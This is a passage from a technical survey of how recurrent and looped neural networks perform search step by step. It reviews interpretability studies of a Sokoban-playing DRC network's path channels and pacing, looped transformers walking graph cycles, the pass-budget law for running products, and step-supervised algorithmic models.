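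A written node name records only one node, so a trace has to follow one branch at a time. In a *continuous chain of thought*, the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token. Ma and Sojoudi mention work by Zhu and colleagues that analyses reachability in this setting. A vector can in principle hold a whole search frontier, for instance as the sum of its nodes' vectors. One thought could then hold D and X, and the next E and Y. Eight thoughts would match the eight rounds of breadth-first search.

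*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes writing out intermediate steps from looping, because writing adds new positions instead of updating the existing ones again. The two methods can still do similar work. The paper describes a construction by Saunshi and colleagues in which a looped transformer reproduces m written steps in m passes. This construction also needs m extra positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so the additional depth is not the only reason it works.

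For continuous thoughts, the schedule would place the kth frontier in the kth vector. A researcher can no longer read the step from the text, so they have to fit a readout map, which may again find a frontier that the network does not use.

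## Plans built over recurrent steps in a Sokoban network

A recurrent network can carry a search forward in its hidden state and act before the search is finished, whereas a language model that reasons in writing carries its search forward in the text. The best-studied case is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push, such as one into a corner, can make the level unsolvable.

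In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward. The networks had no simulator of the game and no built-in planning procedure, so they would have to learn any search through training.

### Ticks and moves

Their design is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(D, N) has D convolutional recurrent layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Most later work concerns DRC(3,3), in which three layers run three times. One run of the three layers is a *tick*:

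sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here f is one tick, iₜ is the encoded image of the board at move t, and sₜ is the hidden state that the network passes to the next move. The three layers have separate weights, but every tick reuses them, so each move has an effective depth of nine. The hidden state has 32 channels per layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. A convolution combines the numbers at a square with those at the eight squares around it.

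The network therefore has two kinds of steps. A tick is a step of computation within a move, while the board stays the same. A move is an action within an episode (one attempt at a level) and can change the board. Because the network's recurrent state carries over from one move to the next, the plan behind the tenth move may have taken 30 ticks, or 90 layers, to build. Guez and colleagues point out that a network without recurrence has to start again at every move.

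DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels from the standard set, compared with 56% for a value iteration network. Guez and colleagues also made trained networks stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level. Each of these *thinking steps* gave the network three more ticks with the same board. With these steps, the solve rate on a harder set of levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose hidden state was not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

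Sharing weights between ticks was not essential. DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers and runs one tick per move, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but eventually solved 94% of the harder levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and all these results measure behaviour, so they do not show what the hidden state contains.

### Reading the plan after each tick

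In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3). They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which direction a box will next leave it in, if any. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held at that square, yet it did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the surrounding squares helped little, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

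Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded these routes after successive ticks and saw them grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Some routes also changed. In one level, the route decoded after the first tick took a box through a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and its target. Over the following ticks, a longer route around the corridor replaced it. When the team gave the network five thinking steps, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

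To test whether the plan guides play, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent choose the long one by adding the probes' direction vectors to the hidden state at a few squares. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90–99% of cases for the agent's path and 56–81% for a box's path. Random vectors worked in 28–34% of cases for the agent's path and 4–32% for a box's path.

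### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

A probe combines many channels, so it doesn't show how the network builds the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels hold most of the plan. They studied a DRC(3,3) from an earlier project, described in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024).

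They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box there will be pushed right. Twenty of these channels track boxes, ten track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Some are short-term and hold pushes due within about ten moves, while others are long-term and hold pushes 10 to 50 moves away. This separation lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Once the first box has gone, the plan for the second moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

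The weights between path channels show how a plan grows. Write Pₐ(x) for the strength of the plan to push a box from square x in direction a, x − a for the square behind, and x + a for the square ahead. Simplified, and without its weights, the update resembles

new Pₐ(x) ≈ g[ Pₐ(x) + Pₐ(x − a) + Pₐ(x + a) + turns + cueₐ(x) − Σ P_b(x) ]

where the sum runs over the other directions b, and g keeps the result within bounds. The real network spreads this over three layers and several gates.

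The cues, which come from the board, are positive beside boxes and targets, where paths begin, and negative at walls and other places where a path has to stop. The terms for x − a and x + a extend a path forwards and backwards by one square, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the weights in these terms *plan extension kernels*. The "turns" term extends a path around a corner. Its weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

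The same kernels also remove bad paths, because they spread negative values as readily as positive ones. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the path and weakened it as far as the junction, where the network switched to the other direction. The new branch then met the path coming from the box. When the team made the negative values near the second wall positive, the wrong path survived and the final plan went through the wall.

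They repeated this test at places in 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

That competition is the last term in the formula. Each direction suppresses the others at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains (*winner-takes-all*). In a level with two equally good routes, both were present at first, but the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within a few ticks. When the team deleted the weights between the two directions, both stayed active. Long-term channels do not compete in this way, which protects plans for later pushes.

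### Tests of the mechanism

If path channels store the plan, erasing what they carry from move to move should do more harm than erasing the other channels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cleared the stored values and let the network recompute them from a single observation. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Some of that gap could reflect the number of channels, so they also cleared random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more as memory, though the experiment doesn't test what each one represents.

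The interventions changed channel values at particular squares in 10,000 situations to try to make the agent take a different action. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and changing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The best results with the earlier project's probes were 82.5% for the box and 20.7% for the agent. Interventions on the channels that pass the chosen move to the output succeeded 99.7% of the time, but those channels act after the planning is over.

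The team found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random starts. An automated method identified about 27 box channels and seven agent channels per network. All four had extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The method's labels only partly matched the hand-made labels for the first network, with an F1 score of 73.7%. The solve-rate and intervention figures come only from the first network.

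Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also tested the network on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it trained on. Its recurrent layers accept other sizes but its output layers do not, so they used a simpler output stage. The network solved the level with the junction at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40, because the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. It solved the 40 × 40 version after they strengthened the kernels that update the hidden state. The main text of their paper gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, a factor of 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

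The repair supports their diagnosis that plans fail because they fade. It is weaker evidence for the specific role of path channels, because strengthening only the kernels of those channels worked less well than strengthening all the recurrent kernels. Their account also doesn't explain why the agent sometimes works on one box, switches to another and returns to the first, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan.

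### Thinking steps and pacing

The plans can cover a whole level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe for box directions on states from the sixth move onwards, when the plan has had time to form. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 moves ahead, while the median solution to a training level takes only 30 moves.

Early in a level, the plan is much less complete, and an agent that acts on it may make an irreversible mistake. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate on the harder levels by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with these extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early without them. However, the solve rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. The network solved one level from outside the training set with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. Some maze networks similarly lose a correct answer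 when they run for too many passes.

The agent also gains time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle, touching no box and ending up where it started. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so training should discourage this unless it has some benefit. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues call the behaviour *pacing* and argue that it gives the network more ticks to plan.

The researchers recorded 13,702 such circles, most of which began in the first five moves of a level. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. The researchers also replaced each circle with as many thinking steps as it had moves. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for 30 moves or more, so walking in circles usually helped only by giving it time to think.

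They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still, for a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 points. The networks stood still more often when the penalty was smaller, but the total time they spent standing or circling hardly changed. This is good evidence that most pacing happens because the network needs time, though some circles may be accidents.

The plan's growth during pacing is weaker evidence. It gained 2.03 squares per move during circles and 1.37 at comparable times outside them. But the plans were also worse when circles began, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%, so they had more room to improve. The team matched the two groups by move number, not by plan quality.

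The network also does not seem to keep a record that it is pacing. A probe for whether the agent was moving in a circle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The agent may simply wander when no push has enough support from the plan.

### What a schedule would have to describe

A 3 × 3 convolution moves information by one square, so a path can grow by at most three squares per tick, or nine per move. Bush and colleagues' experiments suggest that it usually grows more slowly. They designed levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearer box onto its target looks attractive but blocks the corridor. The agent can avoid this mistake only if its plan grows back from the far end to the entrance before the agent moves.

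| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Extra ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 |

Four more squares required three more ticks, or about 1.3 squares per tick, though this figure is rough because the experimenters could add ticks only in threes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report a spread of 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target "within the first four steps" on a 20 × 20 level. The image they cite shows the fourth tick, which would mean roughly two squares per tick. The rate also depends on the route, because paths grow more strongly along straight lines than around corners.

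Even at a constant rate, the plan would not follow a simple schedule, because it grows from both ends. Suppose the row of nodes from A to I were a corridor, with a box at A and a target at I, and the plan grew by one square per tick from each end. After two ticks it would cover A, B, C and G, H, I. After four ticks the two halves would meet at E, completing an eight-hop route even though each half had grown by only four hops.

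A researcher who looked only for a search from A would find H, seven hops away, after one tick and E, four hops away, after four ticks. The order would appear to run backwards, even though both halves grew in the right order. The alignment therefore needs separate variables for the two halves, and more when several boxes are involved.

Pruning causes a different problem, because a path in this network can grow for several ticks and then disappear, whereas breadth-first search keeps every node it has reached. The plan may therefore contain fewer correct squares after a tick than before it. A schedule that assigns one depth to "the route has reached this square" cannot represent a square that the route reaches, abandons and perhaps reaches again.

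The plan may not be stable even when it is complete. Bush and colleagues removed the player from some levels and found that the network still connected boxes to targets. In a few of these levels, the finished plan disappeared after many moves, so it was not a fixed point of the update. When they opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the network sometimes changed its plan and sometimes kept the old one.

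After each push, the network erases the part of the plan that the agent has carried out, so the plan shrinks at one end while it may still be growing elsewhere. Counting ticks from the start of the level therefore mixes building the plan with carrying it out. The board stays still during thinking steps, so they are better for measuring how much the network plans per tick.

DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) both run nine layers per move, but they use layers and recurrent steps differently. Bush and colleagues could read box plans from all three layers of DRC(3,3), but could do so reliably only from layers 6 to 8 of DRC(9,1). DRC(9,1) also took more moves to complete its plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found long plans in a network without recurrence. The network built these plans within a single move and did not improve them over later moves.

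The local update is easier to test than a schedule of when each set is finished. In one experiment, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues started the network with two routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both, as expected from its extension kernels. The experiment resembles an interchange intervention, but it covers only one level.

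The network then chose the longer route. That route's last squares lay in a straight line, so it reached the target with a higher activation and suppressed the shorter route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. Unlike the discounted values in value iteration, the activations don't measure a route's length. The network normally chooses short routes because they need fewer ticks to connect, and the first complete route suppresses the others.

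Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. The 2024 paper had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later work does show competition between routes. But a mesa-optimizer also needs an explicit objective, and it is debatable whether the strength of a path qualifies. Training penalized every move, and that penalty affects the network mainly through the order in which its paths connect.

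## How many search steps a trained loop performs per pass

The rate at which plans grow in the Sokoban network emerged from training rather than design. A looped transformer allows a cleaner test of how many search steps a trained loop performs per pass, because its prompt stays fixed while it runs. Since every pass uses the same weights, we might expect each one to perform the same search step. But different passes might instead do different jobs, as the layers of a deep network do, with no pass corresponding to a search step.

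A looped transformer can, in theory, perform one step per pass. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct one in which every pass performs exactly one step of a general-purpose computing machine. They set its weights by hand and suspect that such weights would be hard to find through ordinary training when many passes separate one output token from the next, because the training signal does not directly supervise the hidden steps.

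### Hops around a cycle

To see what training finds, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small transformers to follow a directed cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives a start node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The model must output the node that many hops after the start. For example, if the cycle contains 3, 11, 6, 2, 9 in that order, the node four hops after 3 is 9.

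As in the tree-climbing network, the search frontier never holds more than one node. Every intermediate node is known, so a researcher can look for nodes 11, 6 and 2 inside the network. The training signal came only from the last layer's predictions, so it did not specify where or when the models should represent an intermediate node.

Fifteen hops forward around the cycle lead to the same node as one hop backward, so no question requires more than eight steps.

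### Loops and stacks of equal depth

If looping helped only by adding depth, a looped model and an untied model with the same effective depth should do about equally well. The untied model might even do better, because it has more weights. Sesodia and colleagues' main comparison is between a four-layer block run for eight passes (3.2 million weights) and an untied 32-layer model (25.7 million). They trained each model five times from different random starts and counted a run as a success if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops.

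| Test | Looped, 4 layers × 8 passes | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.001, extra training signal at layers 8, 16 and 24 | – | 2 of 5 |
| 32 nodes, learning rate 0.0003: hops solved in each of three runs | 6, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

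The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate, the looped model clearly outperforms the untied model. At the middle rate, they perform almost equally well, though the looped model reaches a solution somewhat sooner, after 45,000 training steps on average compared with 55,000 for the untied model. Untied models can therefore represent a solution, and weight sharing mainly widens the range of training settings that lead to one.

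Success still depends on depth. At the highest rate, no model with an effective depth of 8 or less succeeded, and the best looped models at depth 16 succeeded in two of five runs. At depth 32, success also depended on how the layers were divided. Models that looped a block of two, four or eight layers succeeded in at least four of five runs, while those that ran a 16-layer block twice never succeeded.

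Besides sharing weights, the looped models received a learned vector that marks the current pass, and their weights started from different initial values than those of the other models. Three of four runs still succeeded without the vector, so it is not essential. The different initial values may still be part of the explanation.

The 32-node test removes the backward shortcut, because going forward around a 32-node cycle is always shorter for targets up to 15 hops away. Neither model did well. The looped model solved the first six hops in one run and almost nothing in the other two, so these results provide little evidence about long searches.

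Le and colleagues cite a comparison of language models by Saunshi and colleagues, which also suggests that looping layers is not equivalent to stacking them. A 12-layer block run twice averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, while 24 untied layers trained on the same amount of text averaged 29.3. The looped model was worse at predicting text in general.

### The staircase

Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream just before the answer, after every layer. They counted a hop as decodable once its probe beat a control probe, trained on shuffled labels, by 50 percentage points. In the looped models the hops usually became decodable in order and at fairly regular intervals, a pattern they call a staircase. On eight-hop questions, the schedule depended on the number of passes:

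| Block and passes | Schedule for eight hops | Accurate runs that they probed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 16 | About one hop per pass, finished by pass 12, then idle | 3, of which 2 fit |
| 4 layers × 8 | Two passes for the first hop, then about one per pass, with two hops in one later pass | 3 |
| 8 layers × 4 | Several hops in a single pass, finished in pass 4 | 2 |

No further node became decodable in the 16-pass model's spare passes, so the walk stopped at the answer. The model also ignored the backward shortcut. In the one run the team examined, the probes on 12-hop questions found all twelve forward nodes but not the nodes on the backward route, even though four backward steps would have been enough.

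The eight-pass model can't take one hop per pass on every question, because that would cover only eight hops and it answers questions of up to 15. On the longer ones it must move faster, work backwards or do something else. Sesodia and colleagues checked the search direction only in the 16-pass model, so the schedule the eight-pass model follows on eight-hop questions may not apply to twelve-hop ones.

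One 16-pass run does not fit the staircase at all. It answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but hops 2 to 7 never became decodable. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) reports similar gaps in looped transformers on other tasks, mostly where several intermediate values lead to the same final answer and the model doesn't need to distinguish them. That explanation doesn't apply to a cycle, where different nodes always lead to different answers. The model in this run may have stored the nodes in a non-linear form or at other token positions, or it may not have followed the cycle node by node.

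The untied models that succeeded at the middle learning rate look quite different. These are the layers at which each node of a four-hop question first became decodable, in one run of each kind:

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 × 8 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, with the extra training signal | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

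In the ordinary untied model, only the start node is decodable for 25 layers, and the rest becomes decodable within the next five. Two other runs were similar, though in one of them hop 1 became decodable at layer 17. In the other, the answer became decodable one layer before hop 3, so the decoded representation of hop 3 cannot have produced the answer.

The untied model may start searching before layer 26. The probes read only the position just before the answer. Earlier layers may have been joining edges at other positions, as path-merging networks do, with the result reaching the final position late. The experiment does not show whether they were.

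The extra training signal led the untied model to complete successive hops at deeper layers, though unevenly. The signal only trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the same answers as the last layer, without using intermediate nodes as targets. Many training questions were short, so layer 8 could improve its score by finishing one- and two-hop walks early, which may be enough to spread the hops across layers.

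### Swapping states in the middle of a walk

The logit lens confirms the staircase in only one run for each number of passes. In the best eight-pass run, stopping after pass 4 gives the fourth node with probability 0.53, and stopping after pass 7 gives the seventh with probability 1.00. In the other runs, the output head produces only the final answer, even where linear probes can find the intermediate nodes.

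To test causation, the team paired base and donor prompts that had the same cycle but different start nodes. They replaced the base's state at the last position and the first answer digit with the donor's, then let the remaining passes run. On six-hop questions, two of the three main eight-pass runs always gave the donor's answer if the swap came after pass 2 or later. The third did so only if the swap came after pass 6 or later.

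The replaced state clearly determines the answer, but it may not have held the node the walk had reached. When both prompts share a cycle, the model would also give the donor's answer if the state held only the donor's start node or already held the finished answer.

The swap test for a schedule can separate these cases by using a donor with a different cycle and the same start node. If the state after pass 3 holds the third node on the donor's cycle, the network should take its last three hops on the base's cycle and usually end at a node that answers neither prompt. The predicted node appeared more often than chance in only one of five eight-pass runs, where it made up at most 19% of answers, against about 6% by chance. The test failed in every 16-pass run.

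The prediction seems to assume exactly one hop per pass, so a run that was one hop behind would fail the test even if it followed the path correctly. The state may also carry information about the donor's later edges. Until someone separates these possibilities, the evidence that the models pass a single node from one pass to the next comes mainly from the probes. Looped transformers can pass this kind of test, though. Liang and colleagues trained one to apply a list of relations to a starting entity, one relation per pass. When they inserted the donor's current entity, the network applied the base's next relation to it with high accuracy. In a second set-up, the network moved along the list by one to two positions per pass.

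### The budget law

All three looped models in the staircase experiment had an effective depth of 32, and each used 24 to 32 layers for eight hops, or three to four layers per hop. A fixed pace per layer would therefore produce the same three schedules even if the number of passes had no effect of its own. Telling the two explanations apart requires training blocks of the same size with different numbers of passes.

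Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, ran that experiment on running products, the task on which Merrill and Sabharwal had tested ordinary transformers. The elements of each sequence come from a mathematical group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. In the group S₄, for example, each element is one of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The network must output the product at every position:

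pᵢ = g₁ ∘ g₂ ∘ … ∘ gᵢ

Zhang and colleagues define the *convergence time* τ(n, i) for a correctly solved input of length n as the first pass from which the decoded answer at position i no longer changes. How the largest convergence time grows with n suggests which method the network uses. If it stays flat, the network is using a shortcut. If it grows with log n, the network is combining segments in parallel, and if it grows in proportion to n, the network is working through the sequence in order. They checked the measure on a network that had to work in order because each token became visible only on its own pass, and τ grew by exactly one pass per token.

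In networks free to use any method, the solved part of the sequence usually grew from the left by a constant number of positions per pass. This speed, v, closely followed the training conditions:

v ≈ n_train / T_train

where n_train is the length of the training sequences and T_train is the number of passes allowed for them. The results for S₄, all with a two-layer block, were:

| Passes allowed for n tokens | Speed needed | Median speed |
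|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The same two layers can advance half a position or four positions per pass, depending on how many passes are available in training, which rules out a fixed pace per layer on this task. Across 23 networks, speed scaled as the needed speed to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. This relationship also held when the team retrained finished networks. One network sped up from 1 to 2.4 positions per pass under a tighter budget of passes, and another slowed from 2.4 to 1.2 under a looser one.

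Further experiments exposed some exceptions:

- When the number of passes grew only with the logarithm of the length, short sequences needed a low speed and long ones a high speed. Most networks settled at about two positions per pass and left the ends of long sequences unsolved.
- On parity, which asks whether the number of ones so far is odd, speed never fell below 1 to 1.5 however many passes the network had.
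- On A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, speed reached only about 2.5 when the budget called for 4.

The parity networks exceed the minimum speed, although Zhang and colleagues describe the law as training meeting that minimum and never exceeding it. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that faster, equally learnable solutions existed. The data therefore do not establish that training favors the slowest method that works.

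We can think of a running product as a walk on a graph with 24 nodes, one for each rearrangement, where each token specifies the next edge. This is not a search, because the network doesn't have to find that edge among others in the prompt or choose between branches. The training signal is also richer than in a search, because every intermediate product is a required output at some position. The finding that one block can take steps of different sizes should carry over to search, but the exact law may not apply when the search frontier grows and shrinks, because the work per step keeps changing.

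The law fits graph walks less well. With 16 passes for walks of up to 15 hops, it predicts about 0.94 hops per pass, close to what Sesodia and colleagues found. Their other two models would have needed about 1.9 and 3.8 hops per pass to make every walk forwards, or 1 and 2 if they used the backward shortcut. Those models' schedules for eight-hop walks look more like 1 and 2 hops per pass.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) checked this more closely in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using walks of up to eight hops on ten-node graphs. They ran a two-layer block for eight passes, so the law predicts one hop per pass. As decoded by the output head, five of twelve networks advanced at this rate. Two others moved two hops per pass and then held the answer for three passes, and the rest were less regular. With only six passes, three of five networks moved two hops per pass, although an average of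 1.33 hops would have been enough. These results are based on the node decoded most often across all test walks, so individual walks may have gone differently.

Wu and colleagues also examined how fixed weights can produce steps of different lengths. They took a network that had finished an eight-hop walk, applied a learned linear map to the state at each token, and ran the unchanged block once more. With one map, the block advanced one hop in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced two hops in 98.2%. In three selected networks, they then replaced the second layer's attention patterns in the one-hop run with those from the two-hop run, which raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The state that enters the block can therefore determine how many hops the block takes, largely by changing the attention patterns.

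### Patching the running products

Convergence time records when an answer settles, which may be later than when the network computed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the state at single positions during a run. Replacing a state further back in the sequence did not affect positions the network had already solved, but it disrupted unsolved ones. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved at the measured speed, so the order of the decoded answers reflects the order of the computation.

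They also found that networks differ in how they store finished products. In most networks they tested, a corrupted product stayed wrong. One A₅ network restored it within a pass, and when the team inserted the finished products from another input, the network returned to its own answers 99% of the time. A swap can evidently fail even in a network that works step by step, if the network recomputes what the researcher replaced. However, this kind of repair does not explain the failed test with different cycles, because the same models readily followed a donor that shared their cycle.

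### Weight sharing and the serial method

A looped transformer does not have to compute running products in order. Products in S₄ can be computed with a fixed number of layers, and the network could also combine segments in parallel, as in the doubling constructions for graphs. Liu and colleagues found earlier that ordinary transformers, whose layers don't share weights, learn parallel methods on this family of tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight sharing leads training to the serial method instead. Their looped networks still used the serial method when given learned position markers, which a parallel method would need.

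Their own comparison of shared and separate weights is less clear. They built networks with an effective depth of 12 and between one and twelve different sets of weights. The scores are the average accuracy per position on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Group and condition | One set of weights | Twelve sets (untied) |
|---|---|---|
| S₄, equal number of parameters | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| S₄, equal width | 0.21 | 0.26 |
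| A₅, equal number of parameters | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A₅, equal width | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Weight sharing improves accuracy when both networks have the same number of parameters. At equal width, the untied network has about ten times as many parameters and is more accurate. The scores measure only accuracy and don't show which method a network uses, so the claim that the untied networks work in parallel rests mainly on the earlier study.

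### Tests made after the answer has settled

A researcher might test for search steps by removing one pass or comparing what successive passes do. Zhang and colleagues proved that these tests give no information about the steps when applied to passes after the state has stopped changing.

Write G for one pass on a given input, and suppose the network reaches a fixed point h* after pass τ*, so that

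G(h*) = h*

Removing some of the later passes therefore leaves the output unchanged. Any two later passes also have the same attention patterns, internal features and response to small disturbances, because these all depend on the state, which is the same in both. We can't infer from any of this what the network did before τ*.

In the example graph, a network that moves one hop per pass reaches I on pass 8. If it runs for 12 passes, we can remove pass 10 without any effect. Removing pass 10 would also have no effect on a network that found I on its first pass. The test gives the same result for both networks, so that result isn't evidence against step-by-step search.

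The state of a real network rarely stops changing completely, but a second version of the proof shows that the late passes still look nearly alike if the state changes very little and each pass shrinks small differences. Zhang and colleagues observed small changes in 64 trained networks but did not prove that the shrinking condition held.

Those 64 networks show how uninformative the late passes can be. All of them solved the training lengths perfectly, but their success on longer inputs ranged from none to complete. In the 50 networks with enough solved examples to test, removing a single pass never made a solved example fail. Similarity between successive passes did not predict which networks would generalize, although in one group it separated networks that were still computing from those that had collapsed. The share of a 32-token input that a network finished within its training budget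 was a better predictor. In three groups of 16 networks, its correlations with accuracy on longer inputs were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58.

The proof covers tests that observe or skip late passes, but not late swaps like the one in the earlier 12-layer example, which move the network away from its fixed point.

### Extra passes that first help and then harm

If a network works through a sequence in order and runs out of passes, it should make errors at the end, and extra passes should fix those errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the number of passes in trained networks. The table shows the share of positions the networks answered correctly.

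| Network and input length | 4 passes | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₅, 32 tokens | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | – |
| S₄, 32 tokens | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| S₄, 64 tokens | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ℤ₆₀ (addition on a 60-hour clock), 32 tokens | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

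The S₅ line shows the mechanism most clearly. These networks were trained with one pass per token, and they advance one position per pass. At that rate, they should solve 4 of 32 positions (0.125) after 4 passes and half after 16. The table gives 0.13 and 0.51, and the networks finish at 32 passes.

The S₄ networks were trained with only about eight passes for 32 tokens. At eight passes they answer about 22 positions correctly (0.69 × 32). At two positions per pass, they need 16 passes to reach the end, where they get 31 right. By 48 passes they get only 25 right, so the extra passes have made about six correct answers wrong. The solved state was evidently not a fixed point for these networks.

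A network measured to advance v positions per pass should stop after n/v passes, rounded up. Zhang and colleagues estimated v from the training lengths and found that this rule came close to the best possible number of passes on longer inputs.

### Supervising the steps

Researchers can also try to impose a schedule by giving the network a target at every step. The CLRS benchmark, a collection of 30 classic algorithms, does this with *hints*, records of the algorithm's intermediate states. Its usual models are graph neural networks that apply the same update repeatedly and are trained to predict the next hint at each update. *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to looped transformers by training each pass to predict the matching step of a written chain of reasoning.

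Without hints, models tend towards parallel methods. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained models on insertion sort, which places one element at a time, and decoded their predictions after every step on lists of 64 elements. The model without hints had nearly all of its final output after the first few steps, while the model with hints kept some of the original order. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that a sequential procedure may suit such a network badly because the network updates every element at once. Their improved method without hints reached an F1 score of 98.7% on sorting, compared with 95.2% for the best earlier method.

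Hints do not guarantee that a model follows the intended steps either. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's standard model with hints and applied its output decoder early. By step 4, half of 64 test lists came out sorted, although real insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The model had learned to produce the output while largely ignoring the hints. Longer training might have changed this, since the results cover only 1,000 training steps.

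They then built a model that had to pass through a small set of discrete states after every step. Trained on lists of 16 elements, it sorted lists of 128 perfectly. But the design supplied much of the algorithm, including the result of every comparison, and training provided the correct state at each step. The model also received a signal showing whether the current element had reached its place. Without that signal, it sorted no lists correctly, even at the training length.

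Zhang and colleagues tried to force the order through the input by revealing one token per pass, but this worked no better. Their networks learned parity but failed on every group task they tried, including A₅, which some networks had learned when all the tokens were visible. Adding a training target on every pass did not help.

On graph walks, step-by-step targets do work, and they change what the block learns. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of networks, each pair with identical starting weights and data. One network in each pair had a target only after pass 8, and the other also had the matching node as a target after each earlier pass. On a ninth pass, the single-target networks kept the answer, while the step-trained networks moved on to the next node. The learned linear maps could make the step-trained networks advance one hop in 100% of cases but two hops in only 13.2%, compared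 with 66.5% and 50.5% for the single-target networks. Step-by-step training thus produced a reliable one-hop update, but the answer is not a fixed point of that update, so the user has to stop the network on the right pass.

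## Running a recurrent network for longer than in training

If each pass of a recurrent network performs one search step, a user should be able to solve larger problems by running more passes. If a network has learned breadth-first search with four passes, on graphs whose goal is at most four hops away, it should need only four more passes and no new training to reach I in the example graph.

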